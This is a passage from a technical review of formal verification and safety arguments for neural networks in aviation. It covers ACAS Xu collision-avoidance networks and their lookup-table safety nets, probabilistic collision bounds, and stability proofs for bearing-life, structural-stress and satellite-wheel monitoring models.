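Such systems are usually evaluated by simulation, so Bak and Tran compared simulation with their search. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with the aircraft converging vertically. Each encounter began just outside the system's range, with random bearings, headings and speeds drawn evenly from the full ranges. The simulations used the same favourable assumptions as the backward search.

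| | Same altitude | Converging vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by the search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

At the same altitude, the simulations found a collision about once in 88,000 encounters. Nearly all the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. The accompanying text describes the ownship as the faster aircraft, but the averages clearly show the reverse. The slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928 feet per second, so none of the 150 million runs produced a collision close to the one at 390 feet per second.

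Collisions are harder to find by simulation in the vertical setting because a run has to start with the right time to loss of vertical separation as well as the right positions and speeds. At 0.07 collisions per batch, a developer who ran a single batch of 1.5 million would have seen no collision about 93% of the time. From that result, the developer could have correctly concluded that collisions are rare for this mix of encounters, but not that there are none.

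Unlike the backward search, simulation can include sensor noise, manoeuvring intruders and realistic traffic, and it produces a collision rate. Earlier simulations of the networks did this and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. But such a rate does not separate the collisions that the networks caused from those that noise or an unlucky geometry made unavoidable. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure compares the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the 61-second encounter. An assessor who cares about new hazards as well as the total number of collisions would want evidence from both methods.

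### A proof about the rounded system

Most of the early collisions had a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with the ownship restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The search found no path to a collision from any permitted start, for any intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second. It checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

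The quantized system failed for an ownship between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. Refining the grid revealed a collision in the original networks at 964.1 feet per second, in which the system first detected the other aircraft 75 seconds before the two lost vertical separation. When they lost it, they were 498.5 feet apart horizontally, only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit that defines a collision. The proved range is therefore close to a region where the claim is false.

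The proof covers a controller that rounds its inputs, so it does not establish that the original networks are safe above 1,000 feet per second, as Bak and Tran acknowledge. An original network may change its advisory inside one grid cell, and the proof does not cover those changes. The collisions do hold for the original networks, because Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding.

A developer could close this gap by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the deployed controller rounds its inputs the same way as the verified one. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, whatever its size or layer types. They expect rounding to usually reduce performance only slightly. The developer would still have to show that the grid in the avionics matches the grid in the proof. A sensor error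 could also put the aircraft's measured state in a neighbouring cell with a different advisory, which the proof does not allow for.

Checking only once a second leaves a smaller gap. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,100 feet per second each, their closing speed is 2,200 feet per second. They cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so in principle they could do so between two checks. A missed collision is unlikely but not ruled out, because the proof covers every starting position, including one shifted by half a second of flight, and the shifted encounter would usually receive nearly the same advisories and be caught. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks would extend their method to continuous time.

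Bak and Tran also ran their search on the larger ACAS Xu networks at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, and it proved the quantized system safe in 60.6 seconds. The same networks cause collisions at other speeds, so the result depends heavily on the speeds chosen. A reader who saw only the proof, with its speeds in a footnote, could easily think it covered the whole system.

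The 227 hours for HorizontalCAS were processor time, while the backward search's 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors come to at most about two processor-hours. The backward search still used far less processor time, but it proved a weaker result, because the forward proof holds for networks without rounding.

### A bound on the probability of a collision

All of these proofs give a yes-or-no answer, and none allows for an intruder that turns freely or a pilot who sometimes gets it wrong. If the model allowed both without limit, some sequence of bad luck would nearly always end in a collision, and the answer would always be no. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore attached probabilities to the aircraft's movements and computed an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision. (The first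 author is Sydney Katz, not the Katz who led *Reluplex*.)

They used VerticalCAS networks that, unlike those in the 2019 proof, also take the intruder's vertical rate as an input. Their model makes the following assumptions for each second:

- The intruder accelerates upward or downward at an eighth of gravity, or not at all, with equal probability.
- The ownship responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, which stands for a short delay.
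- After an advisory to climb or descend, the ownship accelerates in the right direction 80% of the time and in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

As in the forward method, they divided the states into cells and used ReluVal to find A(c), the set of advisories that the network might give in cell c. Write P(c) for the bound on the collision probability from cell c. Collision cells have P(c) = 1, and for all other cells

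P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that the aircraft might reach under that combination after advisory a. The formula takes the worst advisory the network might give and, for each combination, the worst cell the aircraft might reach. The computation starts with zero everywhere outside the collision cells and applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

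Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the intruder's acceleration, that the three possible responses to an advisory have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the worst cells they can reach have bounds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The bound for the advisory is then 0.005 + 0.006 + 0.06 = 0.071, and most of it comes from the third response, the wrong one. If the network might also give another advisory with a bound of 0.04, the cell's bound is still 0.071, the larger of the two.

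Taking the worst case at every step makes the bound much too high unless the cells are small where it matters. Katz and colleagues first tested a simplified version in which the intruder descends at 90 feet per second. When the cells were fine only near the boundaries between advisories, the bound was 1.0, which is useless. Splitting cells further wherever the possible next cells had very different bounds reduced it to 0.372, and a stricter setting reduced it to 0.0305. A second splitting rule reduced it to 0.0268 but took about four times as long.

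Checking the full model took about 10 days on nine processor cores. The highest bound for any encounter starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation was 0.0605, or about 1 in 17. It occurred with both aircraft descending fast and the intruder about 660 feet below the ownship. When both aircraft started in level flight, the bound was 0.0473.

This is weak evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure should have a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. The two numbers have different units, since 0.0605 is a probability per encounter from the worst starting state. To connect them, an argument would need the rate of such encounters, the share of near mid-air collisions that become actual collisions, and the effect of other protections, none of which the proof provides. If the argument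 assumed that every near mid-air collision became an actual collision and that other protections had no effect, encounters with this bound could occur at most once in about 60 million flight hours to meet the requirement.

The method's looseness only partly explains the high number. Katz and colleagues compared their bound with 1,000 simulations from each of various starting states and with an estimate for the original lookup table under the same model. For level flight, the three results were close, and the network's bound was slightly higher than the table's estimate. Much of the 0.0473 therefore probably comes from the pilot model, in which a pilot accelerates the wrong way in one second out of five. The result is more useful as evidence that the network is not much worse than the table it replaced, although the table's figure relies on interpolation and is not a guaranteed bound.

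The pilot model may be too optimistic in one respect, because it treats each second's response as independent. Under the model, the chance that a pilot responds wrongly to an advisory for five seconds in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A real pilot who has misread an advisory may keep responding wrongly, and the bound would then be too low. A safety argument that cited 0.0605 as an upper limit would therefore need data on pilot behaviour to support the model's response probabilities. Katz and colleagues expect that more computing power would tighten the bound, but the simulated probabilities in level flight are already close to it. A bound near the aviation requirement would need a different pilot model, with evidence that real pilots behave that way.

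## A controller proved to match its lookup table, with a written safety argument

A developer can also argue that the ACAS Xu networks are safe by proving that they give the same advisories as the standardised lookup tables, without analysing collisions. Aviation authorities have already accepted the tables, so this proof could extend that acceptance to the networks. Damour and colleagues took this approach in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. In their hybrid controller, networks handle most states, and a stored extract of the table, called the safety net, handles the states where the proof fails. They also wrote a safety argument of 120 elements for this controller.

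### Comparing network and table box by box

The table gives advisories only at its grid points, so Damour and colleagues had to decide what counts as matching it between those points. They divided the input space into boxes with edges at the grid values. They set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero and fixed the speeds at 438 feet per second for the ownship and 414 for the intruder, which left three inputs (distance, bearing and relative heading) and 304,000 boxes. The eight corners of each box are grid points with known advisories.

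For a box l, write T(l) for the set of advisories that the table gives at the corners, and N(l) for the set of advisories that the network gives anywhere in the box. The box passes if

N(l) ⊆ T(l)

If six corners of a box give strong left and two give weak left, the network may give either of those advisories anywhere inside the box. The box fails if the network gives clear of conflict or a right turn at any point. In 87% of the boxes all the corners agree, so the network must give that one advisory throughout.

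To prove that a box passes, a verifier must show that no point in it gives the best score to any advisory outside T(l). If the corners agree, that means ruling out four advisories. Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a fast, sound verifier that returns "proved" or "unknown", and then ran Reluplex and Planet, which are complete, on the unknown boxes. These boxes were mostly in areas where the table's advisory is a turn. DeepPoly took 14 to 16 minutes for each set of networks, and the complete verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours.

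The networks are also least accurate in those areas. Damour and colleagues note that 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict" at distances above 10,000 feet, against only 15% below 5,000 feet, where the scores also jump steeply from 0 to 15,000. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the original networks with the tables point by point. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where the advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states where it is a turn. An overall accuracy figure would not show this difference, because "clear of conflict" is by far the most common advisory.

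At run time, a check module tests whether the current state is in a failed box. If it is, the controller uses the table extract; otherwise it runs the network. Boxes marked "unknown" also go into the safety net, so a weak verifier increases memory use but does not make the controller less safe. A false "proved" is the dangerous error, because the network then handles a faulty box and nothing at run time would reveal the mistake.

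### How many boxes fail

Damour and colleagues store each failed box as six numbers (24 bytes). They report 974 kilobytes for the original networks, which implies about 40,600 failed boxes, or 13% of the total. For two new designs trained on the whole table, they report 4.1 and 4.0 kilobytes, or about 170 boxes each. However, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, quote 162 and 39 kilobytes for the same study, which would be about 6,750 and 1,600 boxes. It is unclear from the published figures which is right.

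Later results from the same line of work are closer to the higher counts. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from an AI research institute in Toulouse, lists four sets of networks. It also covers the case with five inputs, in which the two speeds vary:

| Networks | Boxes proved, fixed speeds | Time | Boxes proved, all speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 254,670 (84%) | 5 days | not given | over a year |
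| "Adversarial" | 286,023 (94%) | 17 hours | 34,352,549 (93.4%) | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 272,212 (90%) | 32 hours | not given | over a month |
| "Deellip" | 280,000 (92%) | 26 minutes | 34,173,698 (92.9%) | 3 days |

With five inputs there are about 36.8 million boxes, or 121 for each of the 304,000. Even the best result leaves 2.4 million boxes to the safety net. Storing their coordinates alone, at ten numbers per box, would take about 97 megabytes, which is far less than the full table but much more than the few megabytes the networks need.

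### The part of the safety argument that cites the proof

Damour and colleagues draw their argument in a notation from RESSAC, a European research project on certification. As well as claims and evidence, it has elements for reasoning (why the evidence supports the claim), backing (why a reader should trust the reasoning) and defeaters (circumstances in which the conclusion may not hold). In words, the part that depends on the proof runs roughly like this:

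- **Claim:** the developer has identified and mitigated the real-world situations to which the network is not robust.
- **Reasoning:** a network advisory is incorrect if it breaks the box property, so the failed boxes contain all the incorrect advisories. In those boxes, the controller switches to the table.
- **Backing:** the boxes are bounded by the table's own grid values. Where the corners of a box disagree, an advisory inside counts as correct if it matches one of them.
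- **Evidence:** the verifiers' result for each box, and the design of the switch and the safety net.
- **Defeater:** agreement with standardised data may not be sufficient to show that the system conforms.

In another branch of the argument, the table's decisions are the reference for the controller's behaviour, so each part of the hybrid must have equivalent properties and the switching logic must be appropriate.

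The defeater is in the branch on validating the whole subsystem. Damour and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might think the proof is enough, since the authorities already accept the tables. They answer that networks lack transparency, so developers may need further assurance that the properties are correct and complete. They therefore developed simulation tests that compare the hybrid controller with the real table in any encounter geometry.

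Simulation is a sensible addition because it can test what the proof doesn't cover, such as what happens over a sequence of advisories. The network's lack of transparency is probably not the best reason for it, since if the proof covers a box, it doesn't matter how the network arrives at its advisory there.

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022), Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into reusable patterns for safety arguments, based on a draft aviation standard for machine learning, and applied them to ACAS Xu. They describe the paper as a free interpretation of the draft. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the core argument is that the table is the formal specification, so exact agreement with the table would amount to exhaustive verification against the requirements, and the safety net would correct any remaining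 disagreement. This argument depends on the table being an adequate specification and on the box property meaning exact agreement.

### Whether the table is an adequate requirement

Most safety-critical software takes its requirements from the larger system it belongs to. Clavière (2020), in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, argues that this does not work for a neural network, because training data specify its behaviour only at individual points. The lookup table solves part of this problem. It comes from outside the group that checks the network, which may not be true of the ten *Reluplex* properties, and it gives an advisory for every grid point instead of for a few chosen regions.

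The drawback is that a controller proved to match the table also has the table's faults. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties on the tables themselves, and four of them fail for at least some previous advisories:

| Property | Result on the networks in *Reluplex* | Previous advisories for which the table fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved on 41, timeout on 4 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
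| 2 | violated on 35 of 36 | clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | proved on the 1 network checked | weak right, strong right |
| 7 | timeout on the 1 network checked | weak left, weak right |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that properties proved on the networks can be false of the tables, and ask which should count as the ground truth. The conflict is real but smaller than their conclusion suggests. Properties 1 and 2 are conditions on scores, but Boniol and colleagues' encoding of the table holds only the winning advisory. They must therefore have tested a translated version, which would explain why both properties fail for exactly the same previous advisories. *Reluplex* proved property 5 on only one network, and the table may well satisfy the property for that network's previous advisory too. It never settled property 7.

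Property 8 supports using the lookup table as the reference. The table satisfies the property and the original network does not, so checking the network against the table should have caught the fault without anyone having to think of the property.

A mismatch with the table does not always make the network less safe. Katz and colleagues point out that the networks can sometimes outperform the table because they vary continuously between grid points, and the networks performed slightly better in simulations by Julian and colleagues. Agreement with the table is therefore a conservative requirement. It makes the hybrid about as safe as the table, so the safety argument also needs evidence of how safe the table is.

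### One pair of speeds

The 304,000 boxes cover a single pair of speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues argue that this pair is the worst case most of the time, because the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies slower. They acknowledge that a complete safety net would have to cover all situations.

"Most of the time" and "similar" are too weak for a claim about the whole operating domain. They also do not cover faster aircraft, which are within the networks' range too. Bak and Tran's results showed that a proof at one pair of speeds is weak evidence about others. The proof directly supports a narrower claim, that the hybrid follows the table at these two speeds when the aircraft are at the same altitude. The five-input results from ANITI remove the restriction on speed but require a much larger safety net.

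### What counts as correct between grid points

Damour and colleagues say that their system's outputs will be exactly the same as the table's. That is true in boxes whose corners agree, provided that the table's advisory holds throughout the box. In the other 13% of boxes, where the corners disagree, the property allows the network to give any of the corner advisories at any point. If the corners include both strong left and strong right, a network that switches from one to the other inside the box still satisfies the property. The property therefore does not exclude the repeated switching that made Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS proof fail.

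It is unclear how the table applies between its grid points. Christensen and colleagues say that the original implementations interpolate the scores between neighbouring points, while Boniol and colleagues say that the system uses the nearest point. The corner rule follows neither. With interpolated scores, "clear of conflict" can have the best score in the middle of a box whose corners give only turns, because it may be second best at every corner. A network that reproduced the interpolated table perfectly would then fail the check on that box. This error is harmless, since the box goes to the safety net. However, "matches the table" has at least three meanings, and the writer of a safety argument has to state which one it uses and show that the accepted system behaves that way.

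### Checking every grid point by running the network

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), simplified the problem by changing the controller. At run time, their controller rounds each state to the nearest grid point, as Bak and Tran's did. It then checks whether the safety net has an entry for that point and runs the network only if it does not. Since the network receives only grid points, they could run it on every one and add an entry to the safety net wherever its answer was wrong.

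They used HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified open-source systems from the 2019 forward-reachability proofs, with one change to the training. Instead of learning the score of every advisory, the networks learned only which advisory wins, which usually made them more accurate. Christensen and colleagues trained each network on the full table, five times for each configuration, and kept the best run:

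| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

With the safety net, the controller agrees with the table at every grid point. The argument does not need to assume that a verifier is sound, but it still needs the premise about deployment, because an avionics computer may round differently from the workstation and so resolve a near-tie differently. Repeating the check on the target computer would settle this and would probably be quick. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on an ordinary processor, checking every point takes less than a minute for HorizontalCAS and about half an hour for VerticalCAS.

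*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposed the same idea in 2021, with a rounding grid that keeps all the table's points. It also cites earlier simulations in which using the nearest table entry gave effective advice. This supports the rounding step, but the result may not carry over to coarser grids. In the HorizontalCAS grid, the bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can move the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 5,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of about 390 feet, which is large compared with the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision.

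### Why agreement at points differs from agreement over boxes

Without rounding, neither check implies the other. Suppose, for illustration, that distance is the only input and that the table orders a strong right at 3,000 feet and gives clear of conflict at the other grid points:

| | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 3,000 ft | 4,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | clear | clear | strong right | clear |
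| Network A | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| Network B | clear | clear | strong right | clear |

Network B agrees with the table at every grid point, but suppose it orders a strong left turn between 1,400 and 1,600 feet. A check at grid points cannot detect this. The box check does, because the table gives "clear of conflict" at both 1,000 and 2,000 feet, so no turn is allowed anywhere in the box between them.

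Network A gives clear of conflict everywhere. It passes the box check because each of the two boxes that touch 3,000 feet has clear of conflict at its other end, but it misses the table's only turn advisory. A check at grid points would detect this error. The box check can miss such an error only where every box touching a grid point has corners with differing advisories, because a box whose corners all agree allows only that one advisory. Boniol and colleagues describe the regions where the table gives a turn as narrow and complex, so such places may exist, but no published count shows how common they are. Running the network at every grid point as well would close the gap and take little computation.

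Christensen and colleagues do not need to check the boxes because they round every measurement to a grid point before it reaches the network. The guarantee would no longer hold if an engineer fed the network raw measurements instead. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their method to continuous intervals to future work.

### Whether the table still needs a network

Christensen and colleagues compare the size of their controllers with the 4 GiB they give for the full ACAS X table, but their own tables are much smaller because HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds. Its 40 networks cover about 2.15 million grid points in total, so a plain array with one byte per advisory would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the combined size of the networks and safety net. The full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system that HorizontalCAS covers with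 53,792. Christensen and colleagues warn that a production version would be considerably larger, and call their result a demonstration of the method.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the real tables without a neural network. They used binary decision diagrams, which store a function as a graph of yes-or-no questions and merge repeated parts. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 and kept the same advisory at every grid point, which they confirmed by comparing the generated code with every table entry. For this function, the need to compress the table is therefore a weak reason to accept a learned component and the longer safety argument that comes with it.

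ACAS Xu handles several intruders by combining the scores for each, but the diagrams contain only the winning advisory, so they work for only one intruder. The DLR networks learned only which advisory wins, so they have the same limitation and also could not weigh several possible positions of one intruder. The networks that Damour and colleagues chose do produce scores, but the box property constrains only which advisory wins. Two networks could both satisfy the property on every box and still lead to different advice once the system combines each network's scores.

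## Local stability proofs for a bearing-life estimator and other monitoring models

Models that monitor equipment usually have no reference to check against, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, whose lookup table gives an advisory at every grid point. Engineers learn exactly how long a worn bearing had left only when it fails, so they can measure an estimate's error only on bearings whose failure they recorded. For other inputs, a verifier can at least check that the estimate behaves sensibly, for instance that small changes in the sensor readings change it only slightly.

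The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a learned component in a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), which reported in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the component as a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The estimates support maintenance on the ground.

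### What a wrong estimate could cause

If the estimate is too short, the airline wastes money replacing a good bearing, but if it is too long, the bearing may stay in service until it fails in flight. The danger depends on what the bearing supports and whether anything else would catch the wear first.

Collins also submitted the estimator to the annual verifier competition. Its description in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists uses that add information to manual inspections, eliminate inspections, or lengthen the time between them. Overestimating a bearing's remaining life does little harm if an airline keeps its usual inspections, but an airline that drops them relies on the network instead. The description also mentions telling pilots about a component's health during flight. A safety argument written for ground maintenance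 would not cover the hazard of a pilot continuing a flight because of a wrong estimate.

The value of a proof also depends on how serious a failure would be. In the Collins presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) suggests that when a failure would have only minor effects, developers could test the network as a black box and document its data and basic architecture. For more critical functions, he wants evidence of stability and robustness, and a justification, possibly a formal proof, that training introduced no unintended behaviour.

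### The properties as formulas

The network's input x is a window of sensor readings over several time steps, and its output f(x) is the estimated remaining life. The competition version has three convolutional networks, with about 5,500 to 28,000 units, and three kinds of property. The description gives the input changes as percentages but not what they are percentages of, so the formulas below treat them as percentages of each reading. It also omits the output tolerance δ.

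- **Stability:** if |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ p·|xⱼ| for a few chosen inputs j, and all other inputs keep their recorded values, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ. Here p is between 5% and 40%, and 2 to 16 inputs vary.
- **Monotonicity:** if the readings shift in the direction of more wear, by between 5% and 20%, the estimate should not get longer. For a positive indicator that rises with wear, a simple version is: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ (1 + m)·xⱼ, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).
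- **If-then:** if every input lies in a stated range, then l ≤ f(x) ≤ u. This is an output-range bound.

The stability and monotonicity properties are local because x is a point picked at random from the test data. Stability is what earlier sections called local robustness. The competition description calls it "robustness", but Cofer uses that word for how a network responds near the edge of the operating domain. Proving the competition's property therefore gives a developer evidence about stability, and it gives evidence about robustness in Cofer's sense only if the chosen points lie near that edge.

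Ladner and colleagues list 400 to 800 inputs for these networks, so a stability property that varies 16 of them keeps at least 96% at their recorded values, whereas sensor noise would probably disturb all the readings at once.

The simple monotonicity formula compares each shifted input only with the recorded one, so the estimate can still rise between two shifted inputs. Suppose the estimate is 200 hours at x, 150 after a 5% shift and 190 after a 10% shift. The property holds, yet the estimate rises by 40 hours between the two shifts as the wear gets worse. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) applies monotonicity to the sequence of values that one indicator takes within a time window, not to the estimate as a function of that indicator.

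A developer can instead build monotonicity into the model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes an engine-life model with 13 inputs and 333 rules, whose structure makes the estimate monotone under stated conditions. The paper makes no certification claim and reports no solver run. It also states that a guarantee about estimated damage does not cover a failure that does not show up in the model's inputs.

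EASA offers the ForMuLA results as support for objectives in its machine learning guidance. It names the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model as the project's subject, and adds robustness and compliance with intended behaviour in its summary. Monotonicity and if-then properties probably belong under intended behaviour, since they come from what engineers know about wear.

### A stable estimate that is wrong

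Take an invented estimator with one input, a vibration level v in millimetres per second, and an output in flight hours:

f(v) = 300 − 50·ReLU(v − 2)

One recorded bearing had v = 4, which gives an estimate of 200 hours. The developer allows the estimate to change by at most 20 hours.

| Change in v | Range of v | Range of estimates | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 to 4.2 | 190 to 210 | holds |
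| 10% | 3.6 to 4.4 | 180 to 220 | holds |
| 20% | 3.2 to 4.8 | 160 to 240 | violated |
| 40% | 2.4 to 5.6 | 120 to 280 | violated |

A proof for a 10% range also covers 5%, and a violation within a 20% range is also a violation within 40%, because the larger ranges contain the smaller ones. The network is also monotone, meaning that more vibration never increases the estimated bearing life.

To get from stability to a claim about error, the developer needs two more facts. Write t(x) for the true remaining life. Then

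f(x′) − t(x′) = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [f(x) − t(x)] + [t(x) − t(x′)]

The proof bounds the first bracket, and test data give the second. The third is a claim about the bearings themselves and needs engineering evidence. Suppose the recorded bearing lasted 190 hours, 10 fewer than estimated. The proven 5% bound adds at most 10 hours of error. If bearings with vibration this similar differ in life by at most 15 hours, no estimate in the band is more than 35 hours too long. An airline that replaces each bearing 35 hours before its estimate runs out would then be safe.

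Now suppose another bearing also vibrates at 4 but has only 80 hours left because dirt has got into its lubricant. The estimate is still 200 hours, and every estimate in the 5% band lies between 190 and 210. The airline plans to replace the bearing after 165 hours, but it fails 85 hours before that. The stability proof is still correct, but the claim that similar vibration means similar life was false.

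A network that output 200 hours for every input would pass the monotonicity check and any stability check, even one with a tolerance of zero. An if-then property such as "if v is between 6 and 8, the estimate is at most 120 hours" can rule it out. The example network satisfies this property because its estimates in that range run from 0 to 100 hours.

### What ForMuLA reported

According to EASA's summary, the demonstrations provided concrete evidence of how formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but the tools need further development before they can handle models with many inputs. The summary does not give the numbers of proved, violated and undecided cases, or break down the results by perturbation or network size.

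Kirov and colleagues used a two-step method on the same kind of estimator. One step uses abstract interpretation, which bounds the network's output much as interval arithmetic does, and the other uses simulation to look for counterexamples. Wider input ranges and larger networks usually loosen the bounds, which tends to leave more cases unknown.

The bearing networks are still used to test verifiers. The 2026 competition included 62 instances with a total time budget of six hours, or just under six minutes each. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) thank colleagues for the bearing degradation data behind the networks.

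### Airbus's stress model: attacks and bounds before exact solving

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, give full counts for a similar problem. Their networks are surrogates, fast replacements for a slow simulation. Each takes 216 loads on an aircraft and predicts the stress at 81 places in its structure, using two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units. Airlines currently base structural maintenance on worst-case assumptions about a whole fleet. Airbus wants to tailor it to each aircraft's history, so a stress prediction that is too low could delay an inspection until after a crack has grown.

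The stability property allows every load to vary at once:

- Every x′ⱼ lies between xⱼ − 0.05·|xⱼ| and xⱼ + 0.05·|xⱼ|.
- For every output i, |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, and |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)| otherwise.

Ducoffe and colleagues derived these limits from the judgement of Airbus's structural experts. They checked 1,000 test points in three stages, passing only the unsettled points to the next stage:

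1. An adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradients towards inputs that change the output most, looks for a violation.
2. CROWN, a method equivalent to the DeepPoly verifier that Damour and colleagues used, tries to prove the property.
3. An exact solver settles the remaining points with a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

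The table shows the results for two networks that differ in their number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Violated (attack) | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The exact solver found no violation that the attack had missed, so for these networks the attack alone would have sorted the points correctly, though only the proofs could establish that. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that simple attacks may not be enough once training makes the networks more stable.

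The networks were early research prototypes, and about 45% of the points failed. A point fails if any one of its 81 outputs moves too far, so the figure does not mean that 45% of the stress predictions are unstable. Nearly all the violations involved outputs above 10, probably partly because the property's tolerance drops from 1 to about 0.5 just above that value.

Some violations may also come from the physics, because stress in a structure is often a sum of load effects that partly cancel. Suppose the stress at one place is the first load minus the second, and the loads are 100 and 80. The stress is 20, so the property allows it to change by at most 1. Raising the first load by 5% and lowering the second by 5% gives 105 − 76 = 29, a change of 9. A network that reproduced this stress perfectly would therefore fail the property. Running the original simulation on each counterexample would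 show whether the network or the requirement is at fault.

Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits and including stability in the training. Loosening a limit after seeing the violations needs care, as with property 2 of *Reluplex*, but Airbus can ask the structural experts who set its limits whether a looser one is still safe. Engineers commonly assume that fatigue damage grows with at least the third power of stress. A stress estimate that is consistently 5% too low would then miss at least about 14% of the damage, and a stability proof would not reveal the error.

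The relative perturbation may understate sensor error at small loads. A real sensor may have a constant error, but the property does not vary a load recorded as zero, because 5% of zero is zero. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) lists monotonicity in some of the inputs as a further requirement for surrogates, which would bring their requirements closer to the bearing properties.

### A satellite monitor with only two networks verified

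A reaction wheel is a spinning disk that turns a satellite by speeding up or slowing down. A wheel failure may end the mission but is unlikely to hurt anyone. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied an algorithm that detects four types of wheel anomaly, A to D, each with three levels of urgency.

The algorithm reads a series of spin rates and friction torques. Ordinary code fits a friction model to the series, finds the moments when the friction jumps, and counts the jumps by size in two histograms. One network classifies the histogram for anomaly C, and another classifies the histogram for anomaly D. Each network has one hidden layer of ten ReLU units. Simple thresholds detect anomalies A and B.

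Longuet and colleagues wanted to prove that a perturbed series gets the same class as the original. Write s for the series, P(s) for the set of its perturbed versions, DP for the data processing and NN for the network:

NN(DP(s′)) = NN(DP(s)) for every s′ in P(s)

They could not prove this because they knew of no tool that could analyse the Python processing code. Instead, they perturbed each series ten times, computed a histogram each time, and took the lowest and highest value in each bin as an envelope. Marabou, a verifier from the group that developed Reluplex, then checked every histogram in the envelope. It always gave a definite answer because the networks are so small.

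A "proved" result supports the claim about the whole chain only if the envelope contains every histogram that the perturbation can produce. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. If a quantity varies continuously and at random, a new value has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of ten earlier ones. The risk for a histogram bin is probably lower, because small changes often leave the counts unchanged, and the envelope grew little after ten runs. But a histogram could still fall outside the envelope and change the class. Gaussian noise makes the problem worse because it has no maximum size, so P(s) is unbounded.

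A violation is also weaker evidence than usual, because the envelope contains histograms that no real series would produce, including some whose frequencies do not add up to 1. In one example, with noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, Marabou found a histogram in the envelope of a low-urgency C anomaly that the network classified as medium urgency. It is uncertain whether any real wheel could produce that histogram. The Airbus counterexamples avoid this problem because they directly satisfy the property's input conditions.

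The results are more useful for comparing perturbations:

- Scaling the signal's amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected the classes.
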